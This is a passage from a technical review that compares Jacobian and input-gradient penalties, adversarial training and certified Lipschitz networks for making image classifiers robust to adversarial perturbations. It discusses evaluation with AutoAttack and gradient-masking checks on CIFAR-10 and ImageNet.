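| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
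| JARN + one-step adversarial | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

JARN kept 15.5 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD while losing only about one point on clean images. However, its accuracy fell by 12 points between 10 and 20 steps, compared with 1.4 points for the PGD-trained network, so the attack had not converged by 20 steps. Training with random noise alone also gave about half of JARN's accuracy at 20 steps, and JARN's own training includes such noise.

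Croce and Hein retrained the network with the authors' code. It had 93.79 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0.26 per cent under AutoAttack, so almost all of the reported robustness was an artefact of the attack used to measure it. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts was enough to show this, reducing accuracy to 1.89 per cent.

Chan and colleagues tested JARN for gradient masking by attacking it with adversarial examples generated on other networks. They reasoned that if JARN masked its gradients, these transferred attacks would succeed more often than a direct one. JARN's accuracy was 76.7 per cent on examples from a PGD-trained network and 17.4 per cent on examples from a second JARN network with a different random start. Both figures were higher than the 15.5 per cent under direct attack, so they concluded that JARN did not rely on masking.

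A gradient-free attack would not have revealed the problem either. JARN kept 71.43 per cent accuracy under Square Attack alone, far more than under PGD, as expected when gradients are useful. JARN's gradients did lead to adversarial examples, but only after many steps. The checks compare one attack with another, so they can miss cases where every attack stops too early. A simpler precaution is to increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

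JARN's MNIST result also looks doubtful. Chan and colleagues report 98.1 per cent accuracy under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3, without adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST defences with AutoAttack, and none kept more than 93.96 per cent accuracy. The strongest individual attack on those defences was usually the gradient-free Square Attack, which Chan and colleagues did not use.

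### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

A Jacobian penalty could still be useful as an addition to adversarial training. JARN combined with one-step adversarial training reached 46.7 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.9 per cent for PGD training, and took less than half the time to train. But its accuracy fell by 5.1 points between 10 and 20 steps, so its lead might disappear under a longer attack. Croce and Hein's results cover only JARN without adversarial training.

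Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, report a much larger gain for J-SIGR, which penalises both the Jacobian's Frobenius norm and the input gradient. They use a saliency map to select the pixels for the input-gradient penalty, and train the map to resemble the image, much as JARN does. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with J-SIGR had 90.1 per cent clean accuracy and 53.7 per cent under seven-step PGD. Adversarial training alone gave 83.8 and 39.1 per cent.

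These figures are hard to interpret. Another table in the same paper gives 57.6 per cent for J-SIGR under PGD, but the first comparison lists that value under FGSM. It's also unclear how much adversarial training contributed, because the published algorithm perturbs images only with random noise, but the caption of one comparison mentions adversarial training as part of the method.

The evidence against gradient masking is also weak. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy stopped falling at perturbation budgets of 0.5 and above, which they found reassuring because they argued that a stronger attack would otherwise have broken the defence. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. The network must then give every image the same label, so at most about one in ten can be correct, and accuracy that levels off above that means the attack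 is failing.

ZOO, one of the gradient-free attacks Liu and colleagues used, succeeded on 49 per cent of 200 images, leaving about 51 per cent accuracy. That is slightly lower than either PGD figure, which would be a sign of masking if the attacks were comparable, but they may not be, because the ZOO test used a different architecture and possibly a different budget. Seven steps of PGD are too few to establish whether the network masks gradients, and Liu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

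Le and colleagues did use it, for a method that connects the two defences more closely. They apply PGD to each batch and then compare the logits of the clean and the attacked images:

1. Draw random directions in the space of logits, and project both sets of logits onto each direction.
2. Sort the two sets along each direction and match them in order. The total distance between matched points approximates the "sliced Wasserstein distance" between the sets, which training reduces.
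3. For each attacked image, add up the moves that would bring it to its matches, and scale the result to length 1. Call this vector s.
4. Penalise ‖sJ‖² at the clean image, where Hoffman and colleagues would use a random vector in place of s.

The penalty acts mainly on the direction in which the attack has moved the logits. Without adversarial training, choosing directions this way rather than at random raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.5 percentage points.

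The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and then under AutoAttack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The CIFAR networks are wide residual networks, and the TinyImageNet networks are smaller ResNets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty alone | 84.99 / 20.54 | 66.58 / 8.10 | 47.65 / 0.19 |
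| PGD adversarial | 86.54 / 45.77 | 59.77 / 23.28 | 33.81 / 8.98 |
| TRADES | 84.71 / 52.06 | 57.46 / 27.15 | 35.91 / 8.28 |
| Adversarial + Wasserstein distance | 84.26 / 51.97 | 57.69 / 24.35 | 37.05 / 8.72 |
| The same + Jacobian penalty | 84.01 / 52.57 | 58.20 / 28.36 | 37.97 / 8.91 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the Jacobian term, which added 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 gain is well beyond the variation between the three training runs, but the Wasserstein version without the penalty did unusually badly on that dataset. Compared with TRADES, the full method gained 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

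An ordinary penalty with random vectors may add no robustness to adversarial training. Le and colleagues combined it with another form of adversarial training, which compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under Square Attack was 31.32 per cent without the penalty and 30.39 per cent with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They suggest that the penalty made training converge more slowly.

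Their full method passes the usual checks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.86 per cent after one step of PGD, 55.38 after 20 and 55.08 after 50, so the attack had nearly converged, unlike the attack on JARN. Accuracy fell to 24.57 per cent at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and to zero at 128/255.

The comparison with the baselines is more doubtful. Le and colleagues evaluated every network at the end of training, without early stopping, which disadvantages adversarial training because of the overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. Croce and Hein measured 53.42 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, though that network was twice as wide. They also measured 53.08 per cent, at an almost identical budget, for the original TRADES network, which had the same architecture as Le and colleagues' version. Both figures exceed the combined method's 52.57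 per cent, so its half-point gain on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the difference between two ways of training the same baseline.

Researchers compare such results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that had used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defended networks by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, the most robust CIFAR-10 network was 59.53 per cent accurate under attack at 8/255 and 89.69 per cent accurate on clean images. Its developers had used adversarial training with extra unlabelled photographs. Gomes later measured 57 per cent for that network on the small sample and 61.5 per cent for a newer adversarially trained one, about three times the best AutoAttack result for a Jacobian penalty alone.

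## Input-gradient penalties on ImageNet

Networks trained with a Jacobian penalty alone kept at most about 20 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, less than half of what adversarial training achieved. In 2024, a group at MIT came much closer to matching adversarial training on ImageNet with an older and simpler penalty that acts only on the gradient of the loss.

### One vector instead of a matrix

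For the cross-entropy, this gradient is again

g = Jᵀ·(p − y)

where p contains the predicted probabilities and y marks the correct class. The result is a single weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, one for each class, so a penalty on g restrains the logits only in the direction p − y, as Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, point out. In exchange, one backward pass yields g exactly, whether the network has ten classes or a thousand.

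The size of g also depends on the network's confidence. In the two-matrix example, the wrong class has a probability of 0.27, and the ℓ1 norm of g is 0.67. Multiplying all logits by five raises the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 1.8 to 9.0, but lowers the probability of the wrong class to 0.0067 and the ℓ1 norm of g to 0.084. A network can thus lower an input-gradient penalty by enlarging its logits, just as it can lower a Jacobian penalty by shrinking them, without becoming more robust. However, enlarging the logits raises the loss on every image that the network misclassifies.

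Finlay and colleagues also show that training on single-step adversarial images is the same as adding the penalty ε‖g‖ to the clean loss, apart from terms of order ε². The norm is again the dual of the attacker's, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. How well the penalty works then depends on how large the neglected terms are.

### The bounds of Finlay and Oberman

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a bound that includes those terms. They measure the margin m in probabilities, as the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability. Let q be the gradient of this margin and ω(ε) the largest error that a linear approximation of the margin makes at any image, for changes of size up to ε. An attacker can then lower the margin by at most ε‖q‖ + ω(ε), again with the dual norm, so the prediction cannot change as long as

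m ≥ ε‖q‖ + ω(ε)

A small gradient is not enough, because the margin must also be large and the approximation error small. In the earlier example of a network that is flat near an image and steep further out, the gradient is zero, but the approximation error soon equals the margin.

The bound does not certify robustness in practice, because nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling the error and extrapolating to its maximum with extreme-value statistics. For one regularised CIFAR-10 network, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.30 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but their attacks produced one of 58.69 per cent.

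Their penalty is the squared norm, (λ/2)·‖g‖². To derive it, they replace the attacker's fixed budget with a cost of t²/(2δ) for a change of size t. If C is the largest curvature of the loss, the attacker's gain minus this cost is at most

t‖g‖ + C·t²/2 − t²/(2δ)

If δC < 1, the maximum over t is δ‖g‖²/(2(1 − δC)), which is the penalty with λ = δ/(1 − δC). The derivation requires the loss to have second derivatives everywhere, but the loss of the ReLU networks in the experiments does not.

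### Finite differences instead of a second backpropagation

To lower a penalty on g, training has to differentiate g itself with respect to the weights. The usual method is the double backpropagation of Drucker and Le Cun, which Finlay and Oberman considered impractical for large networks. They estimate the penalty as follows:

1. Compute g and divide it by its length. Call the result d.
2. Move the image a short distance h in the direction d and compute the loss there.
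3. Penalise ((loss(x + h·d) − loss(x))/h)², treating d as a constant when differentiating with respect to the weights.

For ℓ∞ attacks, d is sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. The point x + h·d is an FGSM image with a very small budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of h = 0.1 changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.5/255.

Since the step has a finite length, the penalty also includes some curvature that the exact gradient misses. This made a large difference in the journal version, where Finlay and Oberman (2021) compared the finite-difference penalty with the exact one on ReLU networks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, with accuracy in per cent and training time in hours.

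| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 87.38 | 66.05 | 19.63 | 9.9 |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 1, h = 0.1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.2 |
| 7-step adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.8 |
| 7-step adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.1 |

At 8/255, the finite-difference penalty kept more than twice the accuracy of the exact one. It also had higher clean accuracy and took about half the time. Of the five step sizes tested, h = 0.1 was the best. Accuracy at 8/255 was 30.09 per cent with h = 0.01 and 16.14 per cent with h = 1. In the ℓ2 tests, the exact penalty raised the average size of a successful perturbation only from 0.12 to 0.15, while the finite-difference version raised it to 0.81.

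Finlay and Oberman say adversarial training beats the gradient penalty by about five percentage points. At 8/255, that is the lead of the network adversarially trained for 2/255, while the one trained for 8/255 leads by almost 13 points.

They attacked 1,000 images with four methods and kept the smallest successful change for each image. One of the four, the Boundary attack, uses no gradients. This evaluation guards against gradient masking better than those in most early studies of Jacobian regularisation, although AutoAttack did not yet exist in 2019.

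They used four graphics processors to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a squared ℓ2 input-gradient penalty. They reported top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.06 | 9.79 | 1.06 | 20.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.34 | 29.44 | 2.47 | 32.6 |
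| Penalty, λ = 1 | 89.74 | 47.21 | 4.07 | 33.9 |

The stronger penalty took 67 per cent more time than ordinary training, somewhat more than the 50 per cent Finlay and Oberman state in their introduction. It gave considerable protection at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. Top-5 accuracy is also a lenient measure, because the attacker has to push the correct class out of the top five, not just out of first place. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison, since training one would have taken too long, so the experiment showed that the penalty was practical at this scale but not whether it could compete with adversarial training.

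### A Swin Transformer trained on clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison. They used a base-size Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. Their training loss is

0.8 · CE(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The factor σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of ImageNet pixels before they enter the network. With both weights at 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the loss on an FGSM image at 4/255, so the chosen weights emphasise the attacker's gain. The norm is not squared, and the group computed it exactly, by double backpropagation.

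They took a network that others had trained on clean ImageNet images and trained it for another 100 epochs. The adversarially trained network in the comparison started from the same kind of checkpoint and used three-step PGD at 4/255. Its training recipe came from the group that then held the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets.

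| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet, the penalty achieved 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. At smaller budgets the two methods were almost level, but adversarial training had used 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if it had used a smaller budget. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48 per cent and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2 per cent. The record for robust accuracy was 59.56 per cent, from a larger Swin network trained adversarially.

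One batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 seconds with three-step adversarial training. The penalty took about 63 per cent as long as adversarial training and about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results. PGD with 100 steps left 54 per cent accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered that by less than three points. Doubling the iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks changed the result by 0.02 points. Adversarial images made on the adversarially trained network were less effective than a direct attack, leaving 63.59 per cent accuracy. A similar transfer test had failed to expose JARN's weakness, but here the direct attack had also converged.

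Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255. Adversarial training's lead grew with the budget but stayed below ten percentage points, and both networks' accuracy fell smoothly towards zero. Below 12/255, the regularised network's accuracy was still at least roughly 10 per cent, about a hundred times that of random guessing on ImageNet. At that level, a gap of several points is a large share of the remaining accuracy, so the figure of 92 per cent does not apply at larger budgets.

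### What happens away from the image

On clean images, the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 in both the gradient-regularised and the adversarially trained network, compared with 28.7 in the undefended network. The curvature of the loss was also similar, at 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then compared the two networks along the straight line from each image to a PGD-perturbed version of it. Close to the image, the regularised network had the lower loss. Towards the perturbed image, its gradient and curvature grew faster than those of the adversarially trained network, and its loss became the higher of the two.

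Jacobian-regularised networks had shown the same weakness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the Swin Transformer, the flat region covered most of a 4/255 perturbation budget.

The penalty also proved more stable than FGSM training, although the two agree to first order. The group trained a Swin Transformer on FGSM images with random starting points. After 57 epochs it had 52 per cent accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78 per cent under 100-step PGD. FGSM training checks the loss only at the end of a long step, so a network can learn to keep the loss low there while it remains high elsewhere within the budget. Training with the penalty never collapsed in this way. Before it collapsed, the FGSM-trained network was only 0.8 points less robust than the regularised one under ten-step PGD. FGSM training also takes less computation per batch, at two forward and two backward passes, so the penalty's advantage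 is mainly reliability.

### Robustness from gradients that follow edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then tried to obtain robustness without limiting the size of the gradient. They had noticed that the gradients of robust networks are largest along image edges, while those of undefended networks are largest in flat areas. The correlation between the logarithms of edge strength and gradient size was about 0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for an undefended one.

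For their test, they computed an edge map for each image and trained the network so that the gradient of a likely class's logit pointed in the same direction as this map. The network had 76.80 per cent accuracy on clean images and 35.02 per cent under AutoAttack, the latter about 60 per cent of what adversarial training achieved. JARN, which pursued a similar idea on CIFAR-10, kept almost no accuracy under the same attack, but the datasets and networks differ too much to say why.

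Small changes made the method fail. When the group aligned the gradient of the loss instead of that of a logit, training did not converge. When they aligned only the absolute values, the network met the requirement with gradients whose sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, but it was no more robust, so gradients that look right are not enough to defend a network.

### Why the activation function matters

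Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the success of their penalty mainly to smooth activation functions. Consider one hidden unit that adds a·φ(w·x + b) to a logit, where φ is the activation function. Its contribution to the logit's derivative with respect to x is

a · w · φ′(w·x + b)

Training can lower a unit's input gradient, a·w·φ′(w·x + b), by adjusting the bias b only if it can use the derivative with respect to b, which is a·w·φ″(w·x + b). For ReLU, φ′ is either 0 or 1, and φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. This derivative therefore gives no information about how shifting the bias would switch the unit on or off, even though that switch changes the input gradient abruptly. GELU and SiLU, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU, have a non-zero second derivative around the bend, so a small change in the bias there changes the penalty.

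To test this, the group took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They gave the ReLU version the same retraining. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or with three-step PGD, keeping batch normalisation fixed. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and then under AutoAttack at 4/255.

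| Activation | Input-gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 / 6.82 | 59.46 / 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 / 30.00 | 59.34 / 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 / 30.58 | 60.58 / 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points with the penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network performed very poorly with the penalty, reaching a clean accuracy of only 16.94 per cent. A weaker penalty might have worked better, so this may not be the best result a ReLU network can achieve.

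Finlay and Oberman's earlier results support this account. Their finite-difference penalty compares two ordinary losses, so its derivative with respect to the weights does not involve φ″. On ReLU networks it worked far better than the exact penalty. Either a smooth activation function or a finite step can thus avoid the problem.

Smoothness does not make networks more robust in general. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply an activation function bends and trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One of their families is

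φ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

which is SiLU for α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative is α/2. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 54.79 per cent at a value of 7, compared with 51.37 per cent for ReLU, 51.69 per cent for GELU and 48.08 per cent for SiLU. Smooth functions with a gentle bend were therefore no better than ReLU, or worse. In the ResNet-50 experiment, SiLU had given the best results after adversarial training, so its ranking also depends on the network or the training recipe.

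Yu and colleagues explain the optimum by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which they link to accuracy on new images. However, curvature with respect to the input is what limits a gradient penalty. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test such a penalty. A sharper bend would give a gradient penalty a stronger training signal, but only for units whose input lies in a narrower range around zero, so the best value for adversarial training may not be the best for a penalty.

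### Other possible reasons for the success

The transformer architecture explains the Swin Transformer's high accuracy, but not why regularisation came so close to matching adversarial training. With GELU, the regularised ResNet-50 had 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained counterpart, the same share as the Swin Transformer.

Pretraining cannot explain the difference between ReLU and GELU either, because all versions of the ResNet-50 started from a trained network. Pretraining may still have helped all of them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue from earlier work on adversarial training that pretraining changes the exact results but not the overall conclusions, but this may not be true of training with a gradient penalty.

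The ℓ1 norm suits an ℓ∞ attacker, but it was not enough alone. Finlay and Oberman's exact penalty on CIFAR-10 also used the ℓ1 norm, squared, and the model's accuracy at 8/255 was only 19.63 per cent.

The strength of the penalty probably mattered more. In the JARN experiments, an input-gradient penalty had not reduced clean accuracy or given any robustness against ten-step PGD, so it had probably changed the network little. The Swin Transformer, by contrast, lost more than six points of clean accuracy. Such a strong penalty is hard to train with because it dominates the loss at the start. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about a hundred times larger in an undefended Swin Transformer than in an adversarially trained one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed a very low initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight. Without them, accuracy collapsed even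 in smooth networks, which may be another reason earlier attempts failed.

The labels may also have contributed. The training recipe blends pairs of images and their labels, and moves some probability from the correct class to the others. If the penalty uses these softened labels, p − y no longer vanishes when the network becomes very confident. In the two-class example with logits five times as large, changing the correct class's label from 1 to 0.95 raises the ℓ1 norm of g from 0.084 to 0.54, and scaling the logits up further increases it more. Softened labels would therefore stop a network from lowering the penalty just by enlarging its logits. None of the group's ablations isolates this effect.

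In *DREG*, by contrast, an input-gradient penalty consistently did worse than a penalty on each layer's Jacobian. The paper's explanation is that the overall gradient can be small even when individual layers strongly amplify their inputs. But the comparison concerned general-purpose regularisation, so it provides little evidence about robustness on ImageNet.

### The same penalty at 8/255 on CIFAR-10

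A budget of 4/255 favours a method based on a linear approximation. For a smooth loss, the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the budget, so it is about four times as large at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, using a variant of ResNet-18. The network trained with the penalty had 77.74 per cent clean accuracy and 39.60 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81 and 42.05 per cent for their adversarially trained network.

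The penalty did far better than the Jacobian penalties that others had tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but the gap to adversarial training is small largely because the baseline was weak. The group lists a training budget of 4 for the adversarially trained network, apparently half the budget of the attack. A smaller training budget normally leaves clean accuracy higher, as in Finlay and Oberman's experiments, yet this network's was below 70 per cent. The ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training that Croce and Hein had tested was about one point more robust than this network and more than 13 points more accurate on clean images.

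Yu and colleagues trained a ReLU network, also a ResNet-18, with a more elaborate form of adversarial training. It had 85.23 per cent clean accuracy and 51.37 per cent under AutoAttack. The penalty achieves 77 per cent of that network's robust accuracy, instead of 94 per cent, and its clean accuracy is more than seven points lower.

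## From penalties to proven Lipschitz bounds

The robust accuracies so far were measured against specific attacks, and a better attack could lower them. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, one ordinary pass per image gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

### The certified radius

Suppose the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, measured in Euclidean lengths. Let c be the predicted class and k any other class. The gap between their logits is z_c − z_k = u·f(x), where the vector u has a 1 for class c, a −1 for class k and zeros elsewhere. The length of u is √2. A perturbation δ therefore changes the gap by

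|u·(f(x + δ) − f(x))| ≤ √2 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

The gap is at least as large as the margin m, so it stays positive for every other class as long as

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L)

The earlier first-order estimate had the same form but used the Jacobian's spectral norm at one image instead of L. Because L holds everywhere, using it gives a proven bound.

For example, if L = 1 and the two highest logits are 1.1 and 0.6, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.354. In the two-matrix example, the exact constant of 1.5 certifies a radius of 0.471, but the layerwise bound of 6 certifies only 0.118. The actual distance to the boundary is 0.555 in both cases.

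*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) generalises the factor √2 to 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, when ℓp norms measure both input and output. For an ℓ∞ attacker the factor is 2. Most certified networks use Euclidean norms, and their certificates guarantee little against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε in d dimensions can have a Euclidean length of up to ε·√d, so a radius of 0.354 on CIFAR-10 covers ℓ∞ budgets only up to about 1.6/255.

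A certified prediction is stable but may be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under any attack.

Verification programs and randomised smoothing can also provide guarantees. Verification programs search for a proof or a counterexample for each image, but Brau and colleagues point out that complete verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which slows each prediction and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

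### Why a loose bound certifies almost nothing

The inequality applies to any network with a finite L, including one trained with a soft penalty, but it is of little use when L is large. Certifying a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a common budget in this literature, requires a margin of 0.2 for every unit of L.

The AlexNet of Farnia and colleagues shows that the Lipschitz bound depends heavily on which norm is controlled. When they normalised only the kernels, the norms of the two convolutions far exceeded the cap of 1.6. Assuming the other three layers were at the cap, the layerwise bound was about 236, and an image would need a margin of 47 for a certificate at 36/255. With both convolutions also at 1.6, the bound is 10.5 and the required margin is 2.1.

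Small violations also compound across layers. If a penalty leaves every layer's norm at 1.1 instead of 1, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant grows to 2.6 after ten layers and 117 after fifty. A Jacobian penalty is worse in this respect because it gives no bound away from the training images.

A tighter bound helps only to some extent. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a bound provably tighter than the product of the layers' constants, and uses it during training to increase the distance to the decision boundary. The calculation requires much more computation for very deep networks or many classes, and a single constant for the whole input space can still be conservative. Brau and colleagues add that a tighter estimate for a trained network doesn't move its decision boundary. Useful certificates need both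 a known constant and training that produces large margins relative to it.

Capping each layer's largest singular value gives a known Lipschitz bound but can make large margins hard to reach. If each of ten layers has a norm of 1 but halves most of the signals it receives, those signals shrink by a factor of about a thousand, while the bound remains 1. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because all their singular values equal 1.

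### Exactly orthogonal convolutions

Parseval training pushes the reshaped kernel towards orthonormal rows, but does not make the kernel exactly orthonormal or the convolution orthogonal. In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter build convolutions that are orthogonal for any setting of the trainable weights, so training needs no penalty or later correction to keep them orthogonal.

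The Cayley transform starts from any square matrix B. The difference A = B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and

Q = (I − A)·(I + A)⁻¹

is orthogonal. To check this, multiply Qᵀ by Q. Transposing swaps I − A and I + A, these two matrices commute, and everything cancels to leave I. If B has 0.5 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both rows have length 1 and they are perpendicular.

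Written out as a matrix, a convolution on a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels has 65,536 rows and as many columns, far too many to invert at every training step. The Fourier transform splits this matrix into small ones. It expresses an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, and a convolution handles each pattern separately, mixing only the channels. The layer works as follows:

1. Transform the kernel and the input. Each of the n² frequencies of an n-by-n image now has its own small matrix W, with one row and one column per channel.
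2. At each frequency, compute A = W − W*, where the star means transposing and taking the complex conjugate.
3. Multiply the input's channel vector at that frequency by (I + A)⁻¹ to get y, and compute y − A·y. This applies the Cayley transform.
4. Transform the result back into an image.

The small matrices and the suitably scaled Fourier transform all preserve length, so the whole convolution does too. In tests with 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001.

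The construction requires the convolution to wrap around at the edges of the image, and doesn't let it skip positions as strided convolutions do. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, Trockman and Kolter pad the matrix with zeros. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives a version of the transform for matrices with more rows than columns. As Luo and colleagues note, the transform also can't produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue, such as mirror reflections.

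The rest of the network must also satisfy the bound. Trockman and Kolter left out batch normalisation and used convex combinations for skip connections, as Parseval networks do. They trained with a hinge loss, which stops falling once the certified radius reaches 0.5, and found that it worked better than cross-entropy.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of layer, each with a Lipschitz bound of 1 unless stated otherwise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last three columns use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. BCOP is an earlier method that builds orthogonal convolutions from smaller orthogonal matrices.

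| Layer | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 | 67.66 | 65.13 | 59.16 |
| Cayley, bound of 0.85 | 74.35 | 67.29 | 65.00 | 59.99 |
| BCOP | 75.11 | 67.29 | 64.62 | 58.29 |
| Orthogonal reshaped kernels | 74.47 | 68.32 | 66.10 | 57.50 |

The true robust accuracy of the Cayley network at this budget is between 59.16 and 65.13 per cent. (AutoAttack here means only its two versions of PGD, since Trockman and Kolter found that gradient-free attacks added nothing.) That gap is 6.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the network with reshaped kernels. The reshaped-kernel network held up slightly better under attack, but its certificates were weaker, because its convolutions can shrink signals and the bound of 1 then overstates its sensitivity. A PGD-like search found local Lipschitz constants as high as 0.67 for this network and 0.74 for the Cayley network.

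Spectral normalisation of the convolutions, which limits only their largest singular value, did less well, with 71.69 per cent clean and 55.71 per cent certified accuracy. In this direct comparison, fixing all the singular values scored about three and a half percentage points higher on both measures.

These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. A larger network with Cayley layers had 82.99 per cent clean accuracy and 73.16 per cent under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Trockman and Kolter compare it with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that used extra unlabelled images and had 91.08 per cent clean accuracy and 72.91 per cent under attack with a budget of 0.5, about three and a half times as large. The ResNet-50 has no certificate, but its measured robustness was much greater.

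Later work has made certified networks far larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, observe that most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million parameters and often failed to fit even CIFAR-100. LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and kept improving as it grew. It raised certified accuracy there by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1, and set new records on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. But AOL, an older design whose layers are only nearly orthogonal, still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 108/255, with 49.0 per cent.

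An ℓ2 budget of 1 is small for ImageNet. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, it changes each value by 0.66/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their regularised Swin Transformer against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, whose ℓ2 norm can reach about 6. The model's 51.58 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack therefore cannot be compared directly with LipNeXt's certified accuracy.

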